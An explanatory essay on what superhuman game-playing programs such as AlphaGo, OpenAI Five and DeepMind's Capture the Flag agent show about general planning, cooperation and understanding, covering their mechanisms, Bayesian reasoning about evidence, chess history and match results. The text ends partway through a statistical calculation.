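# What superhuman game play shows about general cognitive capacities

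## The games, the programs and the question

A game-playing program is superhuman when it reliably beats the best human players under the conditions in which people have tested it, even if it can still be beaten. Chess programs reached that level in the years after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion. In the second half of the 2010s, programs built on neural networks reached it in games that researchers had considered much harder for machines. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors did so in the board game Go, and OpenAI Five did so in the team video game Dota 2. DeepMind's For The Win agent outplayed strong human players, though not the world's best, at Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena.

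If a program beats the best people at a hard game, what else can it do? Someone who plays Go at the top level can usually also plan a journey and work with colleagues, so people may expect similar abilities from a machine that wins at Go. The builders of these systems also hoped for broader abilities. When OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five, it took the program's play as a sign that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can produce long-term planning, and it hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general". *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) presented its Capture the Flag agent as a step towards human-level intelligence. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still cites such victories as showing that reinforcement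 learning can master strategic thinking and long-term planning. How well a record of wins supports these claims depends largely on what the games demand and how the programs meet those demands.

### Three games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is removed. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent at the end. A player may pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. Both players can see the whole board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the length of a game as about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each. That makes about 250 to the power of 150 possible sequences,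 a number with some 360 digits, so no program can try them all.

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, gathers gold and buys equipment to grow stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report that OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 times per game, and that a hero has between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at an average step. They used a smaller version of the game than professionals play, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units at once.

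In Capture the Flag, each team has a base with a flag in it. A player scores by touching the flag at the enemy base and carrying it home, but only if their own team's flag is in place, so a team that sends everyone forward may be unable to score. Players can "tag" opponents with a gadget that works like a gun. A tagged player drops any flag and returns to base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The maps are mazes or open hills, which each player sees in the first person, with no overhead view. The For The Win agent chooses among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging fifteen times a second, or 4,500 times in a game. Jaderberg and colleagues generated the maps at random, so the agent could not rely on memorising one layout.

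Go is complex, but it has no hidden information and no teammates, so skill at it shows nothing about cooperation. The two video games add both, but they also reward fast and accurate control, which has little to do with planning or teamwork.

### Go programs: two networks and a search

AlphaGo uses two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of weights that are adjusted during training. The policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move. The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it.

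Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's next move 57 per cent of the time in positions it had not trained on. They then improved a copy of it by self-play, in which a program learns from games against current or past versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. Finally, they had the improved network play itself many millions of times, took one position from each game and trained the value network to predict the winner. They used only one position per game because, when they had trained the value network on whole human games, it had memorised results and its predictions for new positions were poor. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome.

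AlphaGo does not simply play the policy network's favourite move. It runs a tree search, exploring possible continuations before it commits itself, and it does so in many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves, at every point taking the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that passed through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose move A starts with a probability of 0.6 and move B with 0.1. After five visits to A, its bonus has shrunk to 0.6 / 6, or 0.1, the same as that of the untried B. If the simulations through A have scored poorly, the search turns to B. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the value network evaluates the position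 there (the first AlphaGo averaged this with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end), and the program updates Q and N for every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most. Researchers therefore measure the amount of search in visits per move. A program of this type can also play without search, choosing moves directly from its policy network.

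Inside the search, the network that imitated humans worked better than the one produced by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that human moves make a more varied list of candidates, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move. The policy network's job in the search is to propose moves, which is somewhat different from playing well on its own.

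AlphaZero did away with the human games. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, a single network supplies both the move probabilities p and the value v, and training starts from random play with nothing given except the rules. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before every move. Each search produces a set of move probabilities π, based on how often it visited each move, and the finished game produces an outcome z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

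(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's immediate guess at a move towards the choice that the search reached after many simulations. The next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats. All of this requires an exact simulator of the game, so that the program can try a move and see the position that follows. Board games offer that cheaply, and most situations outside games do not.

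KataGo is an open-source Go program of the same family. Researchers have used it heavily for experiments because anyone can download and run it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) summarises how it differs from AlphaZero. During training, KataGo's network also predicts things such as the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. These predictions speed up learning but play no part in choosing moves. Its designers also gave it a few hand-made inputs, including a map of the stones that an opponent could capture in a "ladder", a long zigzag chase across the board. KataGo can follow several rule sets, and Wang and colleagues used the Tromp-Taylor rules. Human players usually agree at the end of a game that certain stranded stones are dead and remove them, but under Tromp-Taylor rules a stone counts until someone captures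 it, and an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stone borders it.

### Dota 2 and Capture the Flag: acting without search

OpenAI Five chooses its actions without tree search. Seven or eight times a second, the network receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game, such as positions, health and items, instead of the picture a human player sees. The program then samples an action from the probabilities the network outputs. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from step to step, which gives it a kind of memory.

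Five copies of this network control the five heroes. They have the same weights, but each keeps its own internal state. Because teammates in Dota 2 share their vision of the map, the copies also receive nearly identical inputs, plus a signal marking which hero each one controls. They have no separate channel for exchanging messages. Berner and colleagues wrote fixed rules for buying items, for the order in which heroes improve their abilities and for the courier that delivers purchases, instead of leaving these decisions to the network.

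In training, the newest version of the network played itself in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the rest. A win or loss after 20,000 decisions shows very little about which decisions mattered, so Berner and colleagues added smaller rewards for things human players generally consider good, such as earning gold or destroying a tower, and penalties for events such as a hero's death. They gave later rewards less weight than immediate ones. By the end of training the time horizon had reached 840 seconds, meaning that a reward fourteen minutes away still counted for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

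A further setting, which they named "team spirit" and wrote as τ, fixed how much of each reward the heroes shared:

reward to a hero = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average.

If a hero earns 1 point while its four teammates earn nothing, it receives 0.76 with τ at 0.3, and each of the others receives 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. Berner and colleagues began training at 0.3, so that each copy got a clear signal about its own fighting, and later raised the setting to 1. The name is a little misleading, since the setting describes the incentives in training, not how well the heroes work together.

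Jaderberg and colleagues trained the For The Win agent, or FTW, in a population of 30 agents that learned at the same time, each with its own weights. The agents played two against two. For every game, the researchers drew four players from the population, favouring players of similar strength, so an agent's partner was normally a different agent and changed from game to game. Each agent's input was a coarse image of 84 × 84 pixels from its own viewpoint. The agent has two recurrent networks, the slower of which updates only every several steps, and a separate memory store that it can read from and write to. Like OpenAI Five, it has no tree search and no message channel.

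The reward scheme was unusual. Agents rewarded only for winning the match learned nothing, because the signal came too rarely. The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, but nobody could say in advance how much each event should count towards winning. So each agent had its own reward table, which gave a weight to each kind of event, and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much of this reward as it could. A slower process resembling evolution ran alongside this learning. When one agent was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's network and reward table, with small random changes to the table, so reward tables that led to wins spread through the population. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

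### Skill, mechanism and capacity

People who call such a program intelligent may mean any of three things. The first is game skill, or how well the system scores or wins in one game under stated rules and against stated opponents. The second is the mechanism that produces the skill, here some mixture of trained networks, search, memory and hand-written rules. The third is a general cognitive capacity, an ability such as planning or cooperation that works across many tasks, not only the one the system trained on.

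Stockfish and AlphaZero both played chess at a superhuman level, but they used different mechanisms. Stockfish, a champion chess program of 2016, examined 70 million positions a second and evaluated them with a formula that human experts had refined by hand. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand a second and evaluated them with a network that had learned from its own games. An observer could not tell from the skill alone which mechanism was at work. The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper describes the learning procedure, which is impressive because it worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so the procedure produced several specialists rather than one player with many abilities.

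Planning means comparing the likely results of different actions, some way ahead, and choosing what to do now on that basis. A planner who hears that a bridge on the route has closed changes the route before reaching the river. Habit can produce similar behaviour, because training with long time horizons can leave a network inclined towards actions that tend to bring rewards minutes later, even if nothing in the network represents those rewards when it acts. Berner and colleagues ask whether their agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as possible over the next few seconds, and watching the attack may not settle the question. The Go programs are easier to describe because their search explicitly compares possible futures, though only for a game whose rules the programmers have supplied. In OpenAI Five and FTW, any such comparison would have to take place inside the network.

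Cooperation means adjusting one's actions to what a partner is doing and is likely to do, so that the pair achieves more than if each ignored the other. Adjusting is the hard part. Two people who have rehearsed a dance can move together perfectly without watching each other, and five copies of one network, trained together and given almost the same inputs, might coordinate for a similar reason. A system that can cooperate should still be able to do so with a new partner, including one who has different habits or makes mistakes. FTW's training came closer to requiring this than OpenAI Five's did, because its partners varied, but they all came from the same 30 agents.

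Understanding is the vaguest of the three, and researchers use the word in quite different senses. In a modest sense, a system only needs to contain information about the game. Jaderberg and colleagues say that their agent has knowledge of a fact, such as whether its teammate is holding the flag, if a simple statistical model can recover that fact from the agent's internal activity. In the fuller, everyday sense, understanding a game means grasping what makes things work in it, in a form that guides action and still holds when the surface details change. Someone who understands why a group of stones in Go is safe can apply the reason to a group of an unfamiliar shape, notice when a rule change makes the reason fail, and use it to choose a move.

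## What winning can and cannot imply

People who argue from a program's victories to its general abilities make three inferences, usually without separating them, and each needs its own assumption. First, they infer from the wins that the program is good at the game. Then they infer from its skill that it plays in a certain way, such as by looking ahead. Finally, they infer from its way of playing that it has a capacity, such as planning, that it could also use elsewhere.

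Inferring game skill from wins assumes that the games played are a fair sample of those the claim covers. A program that wins ten games in a week against professionals who have never played it may do worse once they have studied its habits. Small samples can mislead too. In March 2016, after AlphaGo's second win against the champion Lee Sedol, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) that a game against a superhuman player might look evenly matched to human spectators until the machine won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the idea.

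Inferring a mechanism from game skill requires assuming that very few mechanisms could produce play at that level. This assumption is false for chess, since Stockfish and AlphaZero both play at a superhuman level but in different ways. Researchers can read a Go program's search in its code, but nobody wrote the computations inside neural networks, which OpenAI Five and FTW mostly rely on.

Inferring a general capacity from the mechanism assumes that what works in the game would work outside it. AlphaGo's search is a fair example of planning, but it relies on an exact simulator of the game. Somebody planning a journey has to guess what might happen from incomplete knowledge, and nothing in AlphaGo does that. So AlphaGo's planning in Go doesn't show that it has a general capacity for planning.

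### How much a win should change a belief

A win supports a claim about a capacity only as far as a program with the capacity is likelier to win than a program without it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes this exact. If C stands for "the program has the capacity", then

odds of C after the win = odds of C before it × P(win | C) / P(win | not C).

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. If a win is equally probable with and without the capacity, the ratio is 1 and the win is not evidence for or against the capacity.

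Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain program can plan in general. The observer expects the program to win a match with probability 0.9 if it has this capacity, and with probability 0.6 if it lacks it and relies on quick reactions and a great deal of practice. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a win raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 27 per cent.

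Suppose a program that can plan would pass another test with probability 0.8, and a program that cannot plan would pass with probability 0.1. The ratio is 8, so a pass moves the odds to 8 to 4, a probability of about 67 per cent. A program that can plan is less likely to pass this test than to win the match, but a pass is much stronger evidence of planning because a program that cannot plan would rarely pass.

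Repeated wins against similar opponents are not independent pieces of evidence about general planning. If a program without general planning is good enough to win the first match, it will probably win the tenth in the same way. Applying the ratio of 1.5 again for every further win would therefore overstate the evidence, taking the observer from 20 to about 94 per cent after ten wins. A long winning streak can make game skill almost certain while adding little evidence of general planning.

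In practice, the hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of winning without the capacity, which depends on how else the success could be explained. Until someone builds a program that wins in an unexpected way, it is easy to believe that no such way exists, which is roughly what happened with chess.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Long before computers existed, people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play the game, wrote in 1950 that a successful program would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is Chess the Drosophila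 of AI?* (Ensmenger, 2011) quotes this line under Simon's name.

They had reasons to expect this. According to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Newell listed in 1973 what psychologists had found in human players: reasoning, search, planning, evaluation, complex memory and several kinds of learning. The assumption was that a machine would need the same abilities to play as well. Someone who assumed this might have given a machine without those abilities a 5 per cent chance of playing at champion level. If the other figures in the illustrative example stayed the same, a win would then have raised that person's belief from 20 to about 82 per cent, which would have been calculated correctly but from an estimate that was far too low.

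Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with an evaluation function, a formula for how good a position is. According to Chollet, researchers learned how to build a chess program but little about human cognition, and neither the program nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games. The historian Nathan Ensmenger reaches a similar conclusion in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), whose title refers to the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and convenient. He argues that tournaments rewarded deep, fast search and drew researchers away from methods with wider uses.

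John McCarthy, another founder of the field, had made the same complaint within weeks of the match. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would be if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, in which case "we would have very fast fruit flies". Early chess programs had picked out promising moves, as people do, and one Soviet program had rejected moves by analogy with bad moves in similar positions. Later designers dropped these methods because raw computing power won more games.

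McCarthy thought Go programs were weak because a player must divide the board into regions, analyse them somewhat separately and then consider how they interact, and nobody knew how to make a computer do this well. He called such partitioning absolutely necessary for Go. After Deep Blue, Go became "the new grand test of intelligence", according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). Yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without any explicit partitioning step in its search. Its networks may have learned to do something equivalent, but the victory does not show whether they did. Arguments that a game requires a particular ability have a poor record, mainly because they describe how people play.

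Deep Blue's narrowness seems a better reason to doubt its intelligence than its reliance on search. Many disappointed commentators said that the program could not be intelligent because it searched blindly, without understanding the positions. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into smaller operations that are not themselves intelligent, so the workings of a grandmaster's brain would look just as blind if we could see them. His own objection was that Deep Blue was too narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, and he called it a "little bit" intelligent. A program that searches may still be planning, but its inability to do anything outside chess bears directly on whether that planning is general.

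Chollet argues that skill at chess is evidence of general abilities in a person but not necessarily in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that can also learn many other things. A program may have acquired the skill without those abilities. It is therefore consistent to consider a grandmaster bright and withhold the same judgement from Deep Blue. Chollet makes this argument in reply to the complaint that sceptics move the goalposts, declaring whenever a machine masters a task that the task never needed intelligence. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, which others have called the "AI effect". In Chollet's view, the complaint rests on a confusion about why skill indicates intelligence in people.

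### What chess skill shows about people

Even in people, chess skill is a weaker sign of general ability than its reputation suggests. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that only about 6 per cent of the variation in chess skill goes along with variation in cognitive ability. The results were similar for solving new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed.

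The relation was stronger among young players than among adults. For the ability to solve new problems, the correlation was 0.32 in youth samples and 0.11 in adult ones, and it was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Part of this gap may arise because strong players tend to be fairly bright, and when people differ little in ability, ability cannot predict much about their results. In Medical Xpress (2016), Burgoyne compared them with the world's best basketball players, among whom height has almost no correlation with scoring. Height still matters in basketball, but nearly all of those players are tall.

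The correlation also leaves open which way the influence runs. Chess might make people cleverer, or clever people might take up chess and do well at it. Sala and Gobet (2017) examined this question in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* Far transfer means using what one has learned on one task to do better on another that has little in common with it. Chess players scored half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average player does better than about 69 per cent of non-players. Children who received chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than other children on cognitive and academic tests, which would be far transfer if the lessons caused the difference.

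Most of these studies compared the chess pupils with children who were given no new activity. A new activity can raise scores for a while because it is exciting or because the children expect to improve. Only one study gave the comparison group another activity, and it found a chess benefit of 0.10. One study is weak evidence, but music lessons and memory training, for which many more such comparisons exist, show the same pattern. The effect of music fell from 0.25 to 0.03 when the comparison group also had an activity, and that of memory training fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Sala and Gobet conclude that far transfer is rare and that able people are more likely to take up chess and excel at it. The dispute is not fully settled, because *Near and far transfer* reanalyses a later music data set from Sala and Gobet and finds an effect of 0.23.

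If Sala and Gobet are right about chess, a chess master who is also good at planning a business had that general ability before learning chess, and it helped the master learn the game. Chess skill is therefore a sign of general ability, though a weak one. A Go program does not learn the game this way. It starts with random or imitated moves and whatever its designers built in, and then trains on Go.

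These findings also count against sceptics who dismiss a Go program because its knowledge of Go is useless for other tasks. The chess knowledge of human masters seems to be nearly as useless elsewhere. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, and dismissing the program for its narrow knowledge would be an example. The more relevant difference is that a chess master can set about learning other tasks.

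### Measuring how a system learns

Chollet builds on this difference to argue that designers can give a program skill at a known task in two ways. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or they can supply enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, for example, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Chollet imagines a very simple program that stores situations with good responses and, when it meets a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well but would hardly generalise at all.

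This description fits Go less well than it fits Chollet's examples. No table could densely cover a game of that size, and AlphaGo's networks must sensibly evaluate positions unlike any they trained on, so they do generalise within Go. The thought experiment shows that high skill does not require broad generalisation, but it does not show that Go networks are merely large tables.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A measure of it must account for the knowledge the system started with, the experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from anything it has met. Suppose two programs reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. The first learned far more efficiently, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge. Chollet wants the tasks to be new to the designers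 as well as to the program, because designers who know the tasks may work out the solutions themselves and build them in.

He published a first test of this kind, a set of abstract visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on ARC, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which an ordinary score would not show. The latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system into an environment it has never seen and compares the number of actions the system takes to solve it with a human baseline. In *AI GAMESTORE* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues likewise argue for testing on many new games, because a single game tests only a small part of human ability.

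*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test of this sort may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the definition itself. It accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet also measures something different from what people usually claim about game programs. If a program needed a thousand years of simulated experience to learn to plan, and could then plan in many kinds of unfamiliar situations, it would have a general capacity for planning, even though it had learned very slowly. Efficiency matters most when the claim is about learning. For a claim about planning or cooperation, the more direct test is whether the ability works in new situations.

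A program may fail in a new situation for reasons that have little to do with the capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they do so because their hands are clumsy. When psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

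Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which Firestone thinks makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Such obstacles make a failure weaker evidence of incapacity because they bring the likelihood ratio closer to one. In the illustrative test that a capable program passes with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.1, a failure lowers the observer's belief that the program is capable from 20 to about 5 per cent. If an awkward interface makes even a capable program fail half the time, the same failure lowers that belief only to about 12 per cent. Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's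 limitations, or adapting the task to each. Most of his cases come from image recognition, but the advice also applies to games. For instance, slowing a program's reactions to human speed makes it harder to explain a win by reflexes alone.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, it learned without human games, and it was superhuman after three days. DeepMind described it as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The result started an argument about how much success in Go can show about AI in general.

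Yudkowsky had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it outstripped the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from many companies, which would prevent any one project from pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the new program as evidence against Hanson's view. Its design was simpler than that of its predecessors, with one network instead of two and no hand-made features. It had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but his claim was about how simple and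 fast the route to powerful systems might be.

Hanson replied that computer science has always had some simple, general tools that give superhuman results on particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. AlphaGo Zero added another, and he had never said that the collection was complete. Doing most of the work in an economy would take a great many tools in complicated combinations, so finding one more was hardly evidence either way.

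Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about a likelihood ratio, though neither put it that way. Yudkowsky thought that a world in which AI needs large amounts of specialised knowledge should not have produced AlphaGo Zero so easily. Hanson thought that such a world would still produce an impressive simple tool every so often, so the ratio was close to 1. Yudkowsky probably has the stronger case on one narrow point, because specialised knowledge of Go had looked important and turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson has the stronger case about how much Go differs from an economy, since Go offers perfect information and unlimited practice. Yudkowsky has since said that events went further in his direction than he had expected, because later systems generalise with surprisingly simple designs. That argument is much stronger than the one from Go, but its evidence comes from the later systems.

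In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argues against the idea of the blank slate. He treats cognition as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero had a tree search written by programmers, the rules of Go, the layout of the board, and a procedure for exploiting the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Its network also used convolution, a design that recognises the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had neither rules nor tree search built in. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the added structure. DeepMind had not reported testing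 the Atari program on Go, so this part of the argument is a plausible guess.

Marcus and Yudkowsky contradict each other less than they seem to. Yudkowsky was impressed that AlphaGo Zero had no built-in knowledge of good Go strategy, and Marcus points out that it did have a good deal of built-in machinery. Some of that machinery, such as convolution, is useful for many problems, but the rules of Go are useful only for Go. Marcus concludes from AlphaGo Zero's success that its method may well suffice for games like Go, in which two players have opposed interests, nothing is hidden, chance plays no part and the set of distinct moves is limited. The less a problem resembles these games, the weaker the evidence that the method would work on it, although researchers have since adapted the AlphaZero method to some problems outside board games.

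Marcus also lists things that a human player could do immediately and the program could not, such as saying whether the board is symmetrical, counting the black stones, or playing on a board of a different size. Firestone's distinction applies to the question about symmetry. The program cannot answer it because its only outputs are move probabilities and an estimate of who will win, so its failure to answer is weak evidence about what its network has learned. To find out, a researcher would have to look inside the network or set up positions in which the right move depends on whether the board is symmetrical.

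## Results of games against people

Match results bear most directly on game skill, the first thing people infer from a program's wins. How well the results support that inference depends on whether the human players were playing their usual game, how many games they played, whether the program had faster reactions or better information, and whether its opponents could study it beforehand. The famous matches differ considerably on all of these points.

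### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Fan held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks, and some commentators stressed how far below the top that was. Lee Sedol, who held the highest rank and had won 18 international titles, at first predicted that he would beat the program in a landslide.

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol met in Seoul in March 2016. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), they played five even games under Chinese rules, with 7.5 points of compensation for White, who moves second. Each player had two hours, followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds. A member of DeepMind's team placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, so neither side gained an advantage from physical speed. Apart from the opponent, Lee was playing the same game he had played professionally since he was twelve.

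AlphaGo won the first three games. According to the commentators, Lee played aggressively in the first, safely in the second and in his own style in the third. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Then Lee made a brilliant play at move 78, and AlphaGo responded with a mistake. Lee won after 180 moves. The fifth game was close until the end, but AlphaGo won it and took the match 4–1.

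After his win, Lee suggested that AlphaGo had more difficulty playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves, as DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* reported. The players would normally have drawn for colours in the one remaining game, but Lee asked to play Black, according to DeepMind's *Challenge Match*. AlphaGo therefore played White, so the game did not further test whether it was weaker as Black.

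Lee still thought the program was "at a level that can be challenged by humans" (DW, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, 2016). He may have been right about that version. A later one, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against professionals around New Year 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0. These results support the claim that AlphaGo became superhuman much more strongly than the match against Lee does alone.

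### Dota 2, from one player to five

OpenAI began with a one-against-one form of Dota 2, in which each side has a single hero. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its bot's results against six current or former professionals over five days in August 2017. The newest version won 26 games and lost one.

That record covers more than one version of the bot, because OpenAI kept training it between matches. The one loss was to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot had never played against anyone who did that, so OpenAI added the purchase to its training games. Three days later the bot beat Sumail, the leading one-against-one player, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. He then played the previous day's version and won two games out of three. These are few games, but they suggest that results against the bot can depend on which day's version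 was playing.

OpenAI Five, the program for the full game, played its first serious match in August 2018 against a team that included four former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports that it won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. It lost the third, for which the audience had deliberately chosen it a bad combination of heroes. OpenAI had trained the network to estimate its chance of winning. Once the heroes were chosen, but before play began, this estimate was 95 per cent in the first game and 2.9 per cent in the third. Human observers had thought the first line-up about even. The program's results therefore seem to have depended heavily on the choice of heroes.

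Four days later OpenAI Five played privately against Team Secret, a leading professional team. It won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the next two. Later that month, at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship, it lost one game to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and another to a team of Chinese star players.

The conditions at The International were harder, as OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains. The opponents were stronger, and a third party had chosen the heroes for both sides. The rule on couriers had also changed. In earlier games, every hero had its own invulnerable courier bringing a constant supply of healing items, so OpenAI Five could keep attacking when human players would normally have had to retreat and recover. Now each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill, and the program had trained under this rule for only six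 days. OpenAI did not believe that the change caused the defeats, but two games are not enough to separate its effect from those of the other differences.

In OpenAI Five's games against strong teams that August, all five losses lasted more than 35 minutes, while the three wins lasted between 17 and 25. Berner and colleagues describe a similar pattern from early in training, when the program prioritized large group fights over gathering resources. It won quickly if it got ahead but could not recover if it fell behind. A win-loss record doesn't show this difference, which matters when using the record as evidence of long-term planning.

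By April 2019 the program had used about eight times as much computing power in training and had won all ten of its private games against three professional teams, Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a public match, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. The AI researcher Irpan pointed out that one ranking service placed OG about eleventh at the time, but thought that with enough training the program could beat the teams above them too.

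The match against OG used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI Five relied on hand-written rules to buy items and manage its courier, and it received information about the game as data rather than as images. OpenAI had spent several weeks training the program with up to 25 heroes (OpenAI, 2019). It played the added heroes at about the level of the top 5 per cent of players, but it was not improving fast enough with them to be ready for the match. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the game that OG usually play than about Dota 2 with 17 heroes.

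Cutting the number of heroes may also have helped the program directly. Professionals are used to choosing from the whole list, whereas OpenAI Five had practised mostly with the small pool. There are about 4.9 million ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, few enough for Berner and colleagues to compute the program's estimated chance of winning with every one. At each turn, a drafting program used these estimates to pick the hero that gave OpenAI Five the best chance against the strongest replies. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after OG's first choice, and their next two choices raised it further. These figures come from a network that had learned by playing itself, so they may be wrong about games against people. They suggest that OG somewhat reduced their own chance of winning during the draft, which was in a version they had little reason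 to have studied.

### How much a short match settles

If two teams are equally good, each has a one in four chance of winning a two-game match 2–0, so a 2–0 win would not be very surprising.

Statisticians often describe what a result can rule out by giving a lower bound. Let p be the program's chance of winning a single game. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the real one would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For two wins in two games,

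p² = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.22.

Four wins in five games is slightly more complicated, because winning all five would have been better still. The calculation has to include both possibilities:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.34.

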